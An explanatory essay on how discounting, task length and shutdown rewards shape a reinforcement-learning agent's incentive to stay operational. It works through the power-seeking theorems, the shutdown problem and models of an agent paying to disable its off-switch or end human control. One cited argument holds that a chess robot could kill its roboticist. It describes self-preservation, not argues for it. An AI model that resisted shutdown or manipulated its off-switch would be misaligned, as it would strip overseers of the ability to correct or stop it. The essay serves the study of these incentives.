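# How the discount factor and the length of a task change an agent's reasons to stay operational

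## Agents, rewards and being switched off: the concepts needed

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program, called an agent, can learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical reward. An agent that earns reward only while it is running loses all later reward when somebody switches it off, so staying operational can be valuable to it even if survival is not part of its goal. How valuable depends on how steeply the agent discounts later reward, whether its task ends, whether it adds up or averages reward, and what value its goal assigns to being off.

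Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. It earns one point for each parcel it delivers and nothing for anything else, including keeping its battery charged. But it can't deliver parcels with a flat battery, and an hour of charging powers several hours of deliveries, so a robot that is good at collecting points will interrupt its rounds to recharge.

A charged battery has what philosophers call instrumental value for this robot, because it helps bring about something that counts toward the goal. If the designer had added a point for every hour with charge in the battery, staying charged would have final value, because it would itself count toward the goal. The two robots would behave almost identically on an ordinary working day. But if no more parcels were ever going to arrive, the first would have no reason to visit the charger, while the second would keep charging. The arguments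 about shutdown mostly concern instrumental self-preservation, which can arise without anyone designing it.

### States, rewards and values

The standard mathematical model of such a robot is the Markov decision process. Time runs in steps, and at each step the world is in some state. For the robot, the state would include its position, the parcels on board, the parcels still waiting and the battery charge. The agent picks an action, such as driving to the third floor or heading for the charger. The world then moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. "Markov" means that the odds of each next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. The modeller therefore has to include in the state whatever is needed to predict the next step, such as the battery charge.

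A policy is a rule that gives an action, or the odds of each action, for every state. To compare policies one needs a way to turn a long sequence of rewards into one number, and the usual choice is the discounted return:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here R_{t+1} is the reward that arrives one step after time t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each further step of delay. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting in that state and following that policy. An optimal policy gives every state a value at least as high as any other policy does.

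Reward and value differ at the charger. The robot earns no reward there, but being there with an empty battery has high value because deliveries follow. In this model, instrumental self-preservation is only a step that earns no reward itself but leads to states of high value.

An optimal policy is the solution to a mathematical problem, and a trained system at best approximates it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is a theoretical study of what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions. It leaves extending its results to trained policies for later work.

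### How far ahead a discounting agent looks

When γ = 0, every term of the return after the first disappears, so the best policy takes the largest reward available on the next step. A robot with that objective gains nothing from recharging. As γ rises towards 1, the agent gives more weight to later rewards.

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is a convenient measure of how far ahead an agent looks. If an agent receives one point on every step for ever, its discounted return is the sum of the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 this endless stream is worth 10 points, as much as ten steps' reward without discounting, so the horizon is roughly 10 steps. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is roughly 100 steps.

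The horizon is only a rough guide, because rewards beyond it still count. At γ = 0.9, about 35 per cent of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step, and a reward of 1,000 points delayed by fifty steps is still worth about 5 points now. An agent with a short horizon can therefore have a reason to keep running for the sake of a distant reward, provided that the reward is large enough.

### Steps and seconds

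The discount factor γ applies per step, and the designer decides how long a step lasts. The same γ can therefore describe an agent that hardly looks ahead and one that plans months ahead.

| γ | Effective horizon in steps | At 20 decisions a second | At one decision a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | half a second | 10 days |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 seconds | 100 days |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 50 seconds | 1,000 days |

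We need to know how long each step lasts, as well as γ, to tell whether an agent gives tomorrow's rewards any significant weight. If a designer makes an agent act more often without changing γ, its horizon gets shorter in real time. To keep the same rate of discounting per second, the designer has to move γ closer to 1. For example, an agent that decides once a second with γ = 0.99 looks about 100 seconds ahead. If it decides twenty times a second, it needs a γ of about 0.9995 to look equally far ahead. To look 100 days ahead at that speed, it would need a horizon of about 173 million steps, or a γ of about 0.999999994.

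OpenAI Five, a set of agents that OpenAI trained to play the team computer game Dota 2, is a real example of the conversion. During one training run, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. By its account, this lengthened the half-life of a future reward, meaning the delay at which the reward counts for half, from 46 seconds to five minutes. A half-life is about 0.69 of the effective horizon. The agents acted roughly every 0.13 seconds, so the horizon grew from 500 steps, a little over a minute, to about 3,300 steps, or some seven and a half minutes. An increase in γ of less than 0.002 therefore made the horizon more than six times as long.

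A Dota 2 match can last tens of thousands of steps, so even the longer horizon covered only part of a game. The length of a task and the agent's horizon are separate quantities, and either can be shorter than the other.

### Tasks that end, tasks that go on, and the shutdown state

A bounded task, also called an episodic task, ends after a fixed time or on completion, and nothing after that counts toward the agent's reward. Examples are a single game and a delivery round that finishes at six o'clock. Each new episode begins independently of how the last one went. Because the number of rewards is finite, the agent can add them without discounting (γ = 1).

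A continuing task has no built-in end. A robot that delivers one parcel a day forever and a robot that delivers forty a day both reach an infinite total reward, so the plain sum cannot rank them. Discounting is one solution, and average reward is the other. Average reward is the limit of the total over the first n steps divided by n, as n grows without bound. Gains or losses over any finite period do not affect it, so a robot that spends its first year in the repair shop and then delivers forty parcels a day forever has the same average as one that delivers forty a day from the start.

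The model represents shutdown as a terminal state, which Turner and colleagues define as one where the agent stays whatever action it selects. A flat battery therefore counts as a shutdown only if nobody ever recharges the parcel robot. If a caretaker finds the robot in the corridor and carries it to the charger, it has only lost an afternoon.

Modellers use the same device for the end of a bounded task, treating it as entry into a state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward forever. This lets one formula cover both tasks that end and tasks that don't. The zero leaves a finished task's total reward unchanged, but assigning zero to shutdown is a substantive choice. The reward functions that Turner and colleagues study assign a reward to the terminal state as they do to every other state, and it need not be zero. Whether zero is a good or bad result depends on the reward the agent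 would have received by continuing to run.

An agent's stake in survival is the best value it can expect if it keeps running, minus its value if someone shuts it down now. If the stake is positive, the agent does worse by its own objective if it is shut down. If the stake is zero, shutdown makes no difference by that objective, and if it is negative, the agent does better if it is shut down.

The stake measures the strength of an agent's reason to stay operational. The agent will act on that reason only if it has some action that affects whether shutdown happens, and if that action gives up less reward than it saves. A robot with a large stake but no way to influence the switch will behave exactly like a robot with no stake.

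### The informal argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential account of why artificial agents might protect themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off without special precautions. He explains the reasoning in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of his conference presentation of that paper. A robot that is turned off or destroyed plays no more chess, so a robot that ranks outcomes by its chess will rank that outcome very low and act to prevent it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) makes the point more generally. If an agent has a final goal that "extends some way into the future", then in many scenarios it can make the goal more likely to come about by acting later, if it is still around. This gives it a reason now to try to be around.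 Under a fairly wide range of conditions, then, even agents that place no final value on their own survival would care about it instrumentally to some degree.

Omohundro's chess robot shows why Bostrom's supposition about the future matters. The robot has a reason to avoid shutdown because its objective also counts games it has not yet begun. If the objective counted only the present game, which is a bounded task, the robot would lose nothing by being unplugged after the last move.

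*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) states another condition of the argument in its summary of Omohundro. A system that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips has a strong incentive to preserve itself, provided it predicts that its destruction would leave the universe with fewer paperclips. It would lose that incentive if it expected an equally good machine to replace it. Bostrom similarly concedes that preserving one particular body or running program may have little instrumental value for software that can copy itself or move between machines, as long as something with the same goal carries on.

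Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom assumes that the agent fears anything. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom finds the word unhelpful because it suggests a psychological tug. He points out that people file tax returns because not filing would get in the way of much else they want, and nobody would say they have a drive to file.

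*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later restatement of the argument, argues that the chess robot would be ready to kill. If the robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it gains by killing the roboticist, and its objective, which scores only chess, includes no penalty for murder. This conclusion holds only if the robot is able to carry out the plan, its objective has no other terms, and enough future chess is at stake to outweigh the drawbacks. The informal argument gives no way to work out how much is enough.

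Three views differ on what determines the size of the stake. The first is that far-sighted agents will protect themselves, because a shutdown destroys more discounted reward the closer γ is to 1. Its supporters can cite the power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues, which show that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The second is that an agent with a bounded task has nothing to protect after the task ends, so designers can keep the stake small by giving agents short jobs with definite ends. The third is that the horizon matters less than the value the objective assigns to being off, because changing that value can reduce the stake to zero or make it negative for near-sighted and far-sighted agents alike.

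## Calculating what staying operational is worth

We assume an agent earns the same reward r on every step it runs and nothing once it is off. Rewards vary more in real tasks, but a constant reward lets us write the value of staying operational as a short formula and then compare the effects of discounting, deadlines and risk.

Being off is worth 0 to this agent, so its stake is the value of the rewards still to come. If nothing ever stops it, those rewards form an endless stream worth r times the effective horizon:

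V = r/(1−γ)

Now suppose that the task ends in T steps. The agent loses the part of the endless stream that would have started after step T, and that part is worth γ^T × r/(1−γ) today. Subtracting it leaves

V = r(1−γ^T)/(1−γ)

Without discounting, the agent simply adds up its remaining rewards and gets rT.

When a discounting agent also has a deadline, its stake depends mostly on the shorter of its horizon and the time left. At γ = 0.99 and r = 1, an agent with 10 steps left has a stake of 9.56, close to the undiscounted total of 10. With 1,000 steps left, its stake is 99.996, and extending the task adds almost nothing.

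The last ingredient is the hazard, p, the chance per step that something shuts the agent down for good. Let the danger come at the end of each step, after the agent has collected its reward. The agent then gets r now and has a probability of 1−p of reaching the next step, where its prospects are again worth V. So V = r + γ(1−p)V, which gives

V = r/(1−γ(1−p))

A hazard limits how much an agent can gain by being far-sighted. As γ approaches 1, the value rises towards r/p, the reward from an expected lifetime of 1/p steps. If the agent can't reduce a hazard of 1 per cent, the value is at most 100 steps' reward, whatever the discount factor.

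### The price of removing a hazard

Suppose the agent can pay a cost once, measured in reward, and end the hazard for good. A delivery robot might do this by fitting a more reliable battery. An agent that somebody may switch off might do it by disabling the switch. The most it would pay is the difference between its value without the hazard and its value with it:

r/(1−γ) − r/(1−γ(1−p)) = rγp / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−p)))

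For a task of T steps without discounting, the same subtraction gives rT − r(1−(1−p)^T)/p. The table uses r = 1 and a hazard of 1 per cent per step.

| Agent | Value with no hazard | Value with the hazard | Most it would pay to remove the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No end, γ = 0.5 | 2 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| No end, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 9.17 | 0.83 |
| No end, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| No end, γ = 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 | 909 |
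| 10 steps, no discounting | 10 | 9.56 | 0.44 |
| 100 steps, no discounting | 100 | 63.4 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 steps, no discounting | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

A long deadline and weak discounting have similar effects on how much staying operational is worth. An agent with 1,000 steps left and no discounting would give up 900 points to be certain of staying operational, and an agent with no deadline and γ = 0.999 would give up 909. The two values are proportionally further apart for short horizons (0.44 points without discounting and 0.83 with it), because a discounting agent still gives some weight to steps beyond its effective horizon, which it is least likely to reach.

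The value of avoiding shutdown also rises faster than the horizon. Between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the horizon grows tenfold and this value grows sixtyfold, because the agent has more reward ahead of it and shutdown has more chances to occur before that reward arrives. A hazard of p per step removes roughly a fraction p/(p + 1 − γ) of the agent's expected reward. A 1 per cent hazard hardly matters to an agent that discounts by 10 per cent per step, but it removes about half the expected reward if the agent discounts by 1 per cent, and about nine tenths if it discounts by 0.1 per cent.

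The value of avoiding shutdown also depends heavily on whether the risk recurs. If the agent with γ = 0.99 faced a 1 per cent chance of shutdown just once, it would give up at most 1 point to avoid it, which is 1 per cent of its stake. It would give up as much as 49.75 points to avoid the same chance on every step. Halving that recurring risk to 0.5 per cent is worth only 16.6 points, while removing the remaining half is worth another 33.1.

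*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) derives a similar threshold for an artificial agent that can end human control over it. In this model the agent earns nothing on the step in which it acts, so the most it would give up to remove the hazard is lower by one step's reward, or 48.75 points at γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent hazard. For a more short-sighted agent with γ = 0.9, removing the same hazard is worth only 0.83 points. That is less than the 1 point it would earn by continuing its work, so it wouldn't act even if it lost nothing else by doing so. At this hazard, an agent that loses nothing else gains by acting only when γ exceeds about 0.91.

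Saklakov assumes that the agent's attempt always succeeds. The answer changes a good deal if the attempt can fail. If the agent loses only what it gave up to make a failed attempt, the most it would give up shrinks in proportion to the chance of success. If a failed attempt gets the agent shut down at once, it also loses the value it expected from carrying on as it was. At a 1 per cent hazard, an agent with γ = 0.9 would then need a success rate of about 92 per cent to justify even an instant attempt that required giving up nothing. At γ = 0.99 it would need about 50 per cent, and at γ = 0.999 only about 9 per cent. Far-sighted agents will therefore accept worse odds as well as give up more, at least when their present safety is poor.

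*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate their shutdown buttons, without assuming constant rewards or a particular discount formula. The result covers both agents that want the button pressed and agents that want to prevent it. In the formulas here, the agent always wants to keep running because running earns reward and being off earns none. If an ordinary running step earned less than being off, the stake would be negative.

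The formulas also assume that r stays the same whatever the agent's operators do. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to Thornley's first theorem on the grounds that a shutdown request is evidence that continuing could end badly. An agent that treated the request this way would lower its estimate of what staying operational is worth.

### A robot on its last unit of charge

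The parcel robot stays operational by recharging, which takes time it could spend working. Suppose it has one unit of charge left. It can work one more step, earn 1 point and stop for good. Or it can spend four steps recharging, during which it earns nothing, and then work six steps for 1 point each, after which it is back to one unit of charge and faces the same choice.

Working is worth exactly 1. To find the γ at which recharging is equally good, note that at that point the choice the robot meets again ten steps later must also be worth 1, whichever way it decides. The tipping point therefore satisfies

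γ⁴(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵) + γ¹⁰ = 1

The factor γ⁴ appears because the robot waits four steps for its first reward. The left side grows with γ and reaches 1 when γ is about 0.738. The robot does better to recharge every time it runs low if γ is above that value, and to take its last point and stop if γ is below it.

At the tipping point, the effective horizon is 3.8 steps, shorter than the time the robot spends at the charger. If γ is slightly higher, the robot still recharges, because several heavily discounted rewards can add up to more than one immediate reward.

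A robot that always recharges earns a repeating block of six points every ten steps, with a total value of

γ⁴(1−γ⁶) / ((1−γ)(1−γ¹⁰))

Charging is worth 0.12 points at γ = 0.5, far below the 1 point from continuing to work, but it is worth 4.72 at γ = 0.9 and 58.8 at γ = 0.99. More patient robots will also accept a slower charger. With six paid steps after each charge, as before, a robot with γ = 0.9 would accept up to 15 unpaid steps of charging, and one with γ = 0.99 up to 190.

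Now give the robot a deadline and no discounting. Recharging uses up the first four steps, so what matters is how many paid steps fit in before the end:

| Steps remaining | Points if it works on and stops | Points if it recharges |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 |

Recharging is better if at least six steps remain, and five steps make a tie. The same robot with the same battery will therefore recharge early in its round but drain its battery near the end. A deadline and discounting can also reinforce each other. With γ = 0.8 and seven steps remaining, recharging leaves three steps that each earn a point, but their discounted total is 0.9994, slightly less than the 1 point from continuing to work. With this discount factor, the robot will recharge only if at least eight steps remain.

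If the robot maximises average reward instead, recharging is always better. A robot that keeps recharging earns six points every ten steps, an average of 0.6 per step, while the average for a robot that stops falls to 0. A slower charger doesn't reverse this. If charging took 1,000 steps, the robot would still average about 0.006 points per step, which is above 0.

### Discounting read as a risk of shutdown

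In the value formula for an agent under hazard, γ and 1−p appear only as a product. An agent that faces a 1 per cent hazard and doesn't discount therefore has the same value as one that faces no hazard and has γ = 0.99. This equivalence doesn't depend on constant rewards. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that the two agents assign the same value to every policy, and so rank all policies the same way.

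Suppose an agent survives each step with probability γ. Its chance of still running after t steps is γ^t, so a reward r at that point has an expected value of γ^t × r. A discounting agent also multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. We can therefore read γ as the chance of surviving one more step and 1−γ as the hazard, the chance of not surviving it. As the hazard falls to zero, γ rises to 1 and the agent comes to value later rewards as much as immediate ones.

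On this reading, the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the expected lifetime of an agent that doesn't discount. *Death and Discounting* (Shwartz, 2021) states more generally that a decision process with discounted costs is equivalent to one that lasts for a finite but random time. A discounting agent therefore behaves as if it had a deadline but didn't know the date, which is why the table gives such similar values for weak discounting and long deadlines.

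The equivalence holds only while the agent can't change its chance of survival. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) give the example of a discount factor that represents the possibility of someone shutting down a robot, provided that the shutdown doesn't depend on what the robot does. They warn that the discount factor may be inaccurate where termination depends on the state or the action, because it is the same for every state and action.

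Comparing two agents with equal stakes shows how much this condition matters. The first has γ = 0.9801 and faces no hazard. The second has γ = 0.99 and faces a hazard of 1 per cent per step, so its combined factor is 0.99 × 0.99, which is also 0.9801. With r = 1, both expect a value of 50.25. A device that prevents shutdown is worth nothing to the first agent, because that agent faces no hazard and the device doesn't change its γ. The same device is worth 49.75 points to the second agent. If the designer had written all of an agent's risk into the environment and left γ at 1, the device would be worth more than any finite number of points in a task with no end.

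If a designer lowers γ to represent the chance of shutdown, the agent therefore treats that chance as fixed, because none of its actions can change γ. Representing the same chance as a transition to a shutdown state in the environment lets the agent gain by making shutdown less likely, if it has an action that does so. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately makes survival depend on the agent's choices, using a continuation function that gives each state-action pair a probability of surviving to the next step.

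Most real agents have both kinds of discount. Fedus and colleagues point out that designers also adjust γ because its size affects how stably a system learns, so a γ of 0.99 needn't reflect anyone's estimate of a 1 per cent risk. Any actual chance of shutdown then adds to the discount from γ. Lowering γ still weakens such an agent's reason to protect itself, because it reduces the value the agent places on the later rewards that protection would secure, but the agent can still affect the actual chance of shutdown.

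### When the hazard is uncertain

A constant γ corresponds to a hazard that the agent knows exactly. Fedus and colleagues, following a 1998 analysis by Sozou, ask what happens when it doesn't. Suppose the hazard is constant but unknown, and the agent's beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k: low hazards are the most likely, and higher ones become steadily less so. Averaging the chance of survival over all these possible hazards gives

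1/(1 + kt)

This is hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on a reward falls quickly with delay at first and then more and more slowly, because an agent that survives a long time probably faces a low hazard. Fedus and colleagues cite many experiments in which people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount delayed rewards in roughly this way. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) extends the correspondence between discounting and survival to hazards that change over time. The discount on a reward at time t equals the chance that the process hasn't ended by then.

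The slow decline of the hyperbolic weight matters most for the agent's stake in survival. With k = 0.01, the hyperbolic weight is 0.5 after 100 steps, while a constant γ of 0.99 gives an exponential weight of 0.37. After 1,000 steps the hyperbolic weight is 0.09, about 2,000 times the exponential one. At 1 point per step, a 1,000-step task is worth about 240 points to the hyperbolic agent and 100 to the exponential agent. If the task lasts a million steps, the hyperbolic agent's stake grows to about 920 while the exponential agent's stays at 100. If the task never ends, the hyperbolic agent's stake has no upper limit. Fedus and colleagues avoid such infinite values by considering only tasks that end.

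The researchers tested hyperbolic discounting in Pathworld, a small simulated environment where an agent chooses one of several paths and collects a reward at the end if it survives. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i points. They trained the agent without any hazard, then evaluated it under an unknown hazard that was redrawn for each episode and had a mean of 0.05. The hyperbolic agent's estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the most accurate agent with a single γ.

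An agent with γ = 0.975 picked the best path but misjudged the value of the others. In Pathworld, a path of 100 steps pays 10 points and is worth 1.67 after accounting for the unknown hazard. The agent with γ = 0.975 would value it at only 0.80. An agent that mistakes an uncertain hazard for a known one can undervalue its distant future by half or more. However, the researchers had matched the hyperbolic agent's beliefs to the true hazard, which favoured it. When they drew the hazard from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, only slightly below the 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

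Hyperbolic discounting can also make an agent abandon its own plans. Fedus and colleagues give the example of a stranger who offers a million dollars today or 1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million today, but many would wait the extra day if the same sums were offered after 365 and 366 days. An exponential discounter never switches like this, because delaying both rewards equally multiplies their values by the same factor.

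The parcel robot can fall into the same pattern. Suppose it discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and reaches its last unit of charge with 11 steps of its round remaining. If it recharges, it can work seven of those steps. One step before the choice, it values the one point from continuing to work at 0.50 and the seven points from recharging at 0.82, so it plans to recharge. When the choice arrives, it values continuing to work at 1 and recharging at 0.94, so it earns the one point and runs out of charge.

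The robot reverses its plan because it restarts its discount function at every decision, as if it had learned nothing by surviving. If its discounting came from uncertainty about a hazard, it would treat each step survived as evidence that the hazard is low. After one step it would discount the future less steeply, value recharging at 1.64 and continuing to work at 1, and keep to its plan.

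## The view that far-sighted agents will protect themselves

The parcel robot avoids shutdown because its designer rewards it for deliveries and gives it nothing for being off. Supporters of the far-sighted view argue more broadly that most goals would give an agent a reason to stay on, because a running agent has more ways to get what it wants. They also argue that this reason grows stronger the further ahead the agent looks.

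The best-developed case for this view is a set of theorems about Markov decision processes. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the first of them, for goals picked at random, in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019). The final version, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), covers a much wider class of goals. Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed, vary the goal, and ask which actions are best for the largest number of goals. The theorems don't depend on AI having a survival instinct. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that AI never developed one because it never needed to evolve.

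### Visit distributions and POWER

A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a reward. To compare goals, Turner and colleagues first describe what an agent can do without mentioning rewards. For each policy, they list how often the agent would visit each state, counting a visit t steps from now as γ^t of a visit. This list is the policy's visit distribution.

Suppose the parcel robot starts in the lobby, enters the lift on the next step and then stays in the mail room for ever. Its visit distribution is 1 for the lobby, γ for the lift and γ²/(1−γ) for the mail room. At γ = 0.9 these are 1, 0.9 and 8.1. Every visit distribution at this γ adds up to 10, the effective horizon. The value of the path is the sum of each entry multiplied by that state's reward. If only the mail room gives a reward, of 1 point per visit, the path is worth 8.1, compared with 0.9 if only the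 lift gives that reward.

A state that offers many different visit distributions suits many different goals. Turner and colleagues turn this idea into a number that they call POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the value of state s under an optimal policy, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change which state it is in now. The factor (1−γ)/γ converts the discounted total of later rewards into a rate per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1. POWER is therefore the rate of reward an agent could expect from s if it learned its goal only after arriving there.

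The final version of the paper gives an example in which each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in the shutdown state can only stay there, so its POWER is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards. Neither figure depends on γ.

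Patience still makes a difference, because POWER is a rate per step and a patient agent gives weight to more steps. The agent with two options leads by an average of (1/6)γ/(1−γ) in total later reward, which is 0.17 points at γ = 0.5, 1.5 points at γ = 0.9 and 16.5 points at γ = 0.99.

POWER does depend on γ when options take time to reach. The 2019 version compares two starting states. From the first, the agent can immediately choose between two permanent states. From the second, it has to wait a step and can then choose among three. The first has a POWER of 2/3, and the second has a POWER of 1/2 + γ/4, which is larger only if γ is above 2/3.

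Shutdown differs from moving around a grid because the agent can't reverse it. Suppose an agent in a three-by-three grid can stay put or move one square up, down, left or right. When γ is close to 0, its POWER is 3/4 in a corner, where it has three possible next squares, and 5/6 in the centre, where it has five. As γ approaches 1, both figures rise to 9/10, because the agent can reach the best of the nine squares from anywhere.

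In simulations of a larger maze, POWER also depends less on a cell's immediate surroundings and more on its position in the whole maze as γ rises. At γ = 0.01, POWER is about equal at all the junctions. At γ = 0.99, it is highest in a few cells near the centre, which are close to everything else. But the agent can always walk back from a poor position, so the differences in POWER between cells disappear as γ approaches 1. In the three-by-three grid, an agent that starts in the wrong square never loses more than four points, whatever the value of γ. An agent can't return from shutdown, so the average loss from being off grows without limit, in proportion to γ/(1−γ).

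### How many goals favour staying on

POWER averages over goals, but we can also ask what share of goals make staying on the best choice. Suppose an agent must choose between being off and entering a hub, from which it moves to one of nine rooms and stays there forever. Every state, including off, has an independent random reward from the same distribution.

At γ = 0, the agent compares only the reward for being off with the reward for the hub, so off is best for half of all reward functions. As γ approaches 1, the reward for the single step in the hub stops mattering, and the agent chooses the best of ten permanent states. Off is the best of these for a tenth of reward functions.

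If all rewards between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the hub's reward averages 0.5 and the best room's averages 0.9. Off is best when its reward exceeds (1−γ) times the hub's reward plus γ times the best room's reward, so the share of reward functions for which off is best is 0.5 − 0.4γ. If the agent has to pass through ten states before it can choose a room, instead of one, the share is 0.5 − 0.4γ¹⁰.

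| γ | Share of goals for which off is best | The same share with ten states to pass through | Average lead of running over off, with one hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 50% | 0.4 points |
| 0.9 | 14% | 36% | 3.6 points |
| 0.99 | 10.4% | 13.8% | 39.6 points |
| 0.999 | 10.0% | 10.4% | 399.6 points |

Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.999 increases the share of goals that favour staying on only from 86 to 90 per cent, but it increases the average advantage of running over being off more than a hundredfold. The discount factor has a larger effect on the share of goals when the agent must take a long detour to stay on. At γ = 0.9, more than a third of agents that face ten intermediate states prefer to be off.

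Turner and colleagues prove the limiting result for any continuous distribution of rewards that is the same for every state. In their example, the agent can end up in shutdown or in one of ten other permanent states, and avoiding shutdown is best for 10/11 of reward functions once γ is close enough to 1. They say the same fraction applies when shutdown will happen unless the agent prevents it, however complicated the preventive action is. But a complicated action takes time and so needs a higher γ, as the table shows.

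The 2019 version also shows that this bias depends entirely on looking ahead. With random rewards of this kind, no action is more likely than another to be optimal at γ = 0. A bias appears only in environments where some reward function would change the agent's choice as γ rises, which requires a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. If the agent could enter off or any of the nine rooms directly, off would be best for a tenth of goals at every γ, as would each room. The hub makes the choice depend on γ because a short-sighted agent gives little weight to rewards in the rooms behind it.

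As γ rises, an agent's preference between two paths can reverse at most 2n−2 times in an environment with n states, so past some value of γ its choice no longer changes. That value depends on the rewards. Suppose an agent can get 0.995 points per step immediately, or wait one unpaid step and then get 1 point per step. At γ = 0.99 it takes the smaller reward, and it waits only if γ is above 0.995. Bringing the two rewards closer together moves this threshold arbitrarily close to 1, so no γ below 1 is high enough to ensure that the choice has stopped changing for every goal.

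### What "most" means in the final version

Real designers don't draw rewards at random, and the final version of the paper drops that assumption. It instead considers the permutations of a reward function, which are the functions we get by shuffling its rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues say that a comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations agree with the comparison as contradict it. Ties count for neither side, and an even split still qualifies as "most".

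The proofs work by swapping rewards between states. Suppose that the paths open to a running agent include a copy of every path open to an agent that is off, where exchanging some states turns one into the other. Exchanging the rewards of those states then turns a reward function that favours being off into one that favours running, so each permutation of the rewards that favours being off is matched by one that favours running. If running also offers some worthwhile path beyond the copy, then for at least some sets of reward values, a clear majority of permutations favour running.

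Two results of this kind hold at every γ. By Proposition 6.6, a state with more options has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. By Proposition 6.9, an action that keeps more options open is optimal at least as often as one that keeps fewer. Both results require the copied paths to match step for step, and shutdown often doesn't meet this condition for Proposition 6.9. An agent that chooses shutdown is in its permanent state from the next step onwards, but one that chooses the hub spends a step there first, so none of its paths matches the shutdown path.

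Reducing the nine rooms to one shows why this matters. The four states are then the start, off, the hub and the room. Give three of them a reward of 1 and the fourth a reward of 0. If the 0 falls on off, running is better. If it falls on the hub or the room, off is better, because a running agent receives the 0 at least once. If it falls on the start, the choice makes no difference. At every γ strictly between 0 and 1, off is therefore better under two of the four permutations and running is better under one. If the agent could stay in the hub indefinitely, it would have a path that matched being off, and Proposition 6.9 would apply at every γ.

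The results for average reward need much weaker symmetries. The average reward an agent receives depends only on the share of time it spends in each state in the long run, so passing through a hub doesn't affect the choice of an agent that maximises it. Theorem 6.13 shows that such agents tend to end up in larger sets of long-run outcomes. Corollary 6.14 follows from this and shows that they tend not to end up in any particular permanent state if they could reach others.

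A far-sighted agent may still pass through a state that it tends not to stay in for ever, as a robot might cross the middle of a room. But an agent can't leave the shutdown state, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which a player about to meet a ghost can go one way and reach a single "game over" state, or go the other and be able to reach thousands of long-run outcomes. For most reward functions, an average-reward agent avoids the ghost, even though few of those functions resemble the game's actual score.

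The paper's general proof of shutdown avoidance is therefore about average reward. To extend it to discounting agents, Turner and colleagues show that POWER changes continuously as γ approaches 1. If an action leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1, it also does so at every γ close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the environment and the rewards.

The continuity result is also limited to POWER, and the action that leads to more POWER is not always the one more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, yet going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions. For the other two thirds, the more powerful state is a detour. The final version leaves the link between optimal behaviour at γ = 1 and at γ slightly below 1 to future work. The 2019 result partly fills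 this gap by giving the share of optimal policies in the limit as γ approaches 1, but only for independent random rewards and deterministic environments.

The theorems also assume a finite environment that the agent can observe fully. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted agents will accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have since built on their model to study trained agents.

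### What far-sighted agents would pay

Counting the goals that give an agent reason to avoid shutdown shows how common such goals are, but not how much the agent would give up to avoid it. Thornley proves that more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate their shutdown buttons. This theorem builds on an earlier result about whether an agent will try to cause or prevent the pressing of its button.

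Thorstad sets out the assumptions behind that earlier result. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, and its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. It prefers higher chances of better outcomes, satisfies a weak version of the independence rule of expected utility theory, and plans by working backwards from its last decision. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed.

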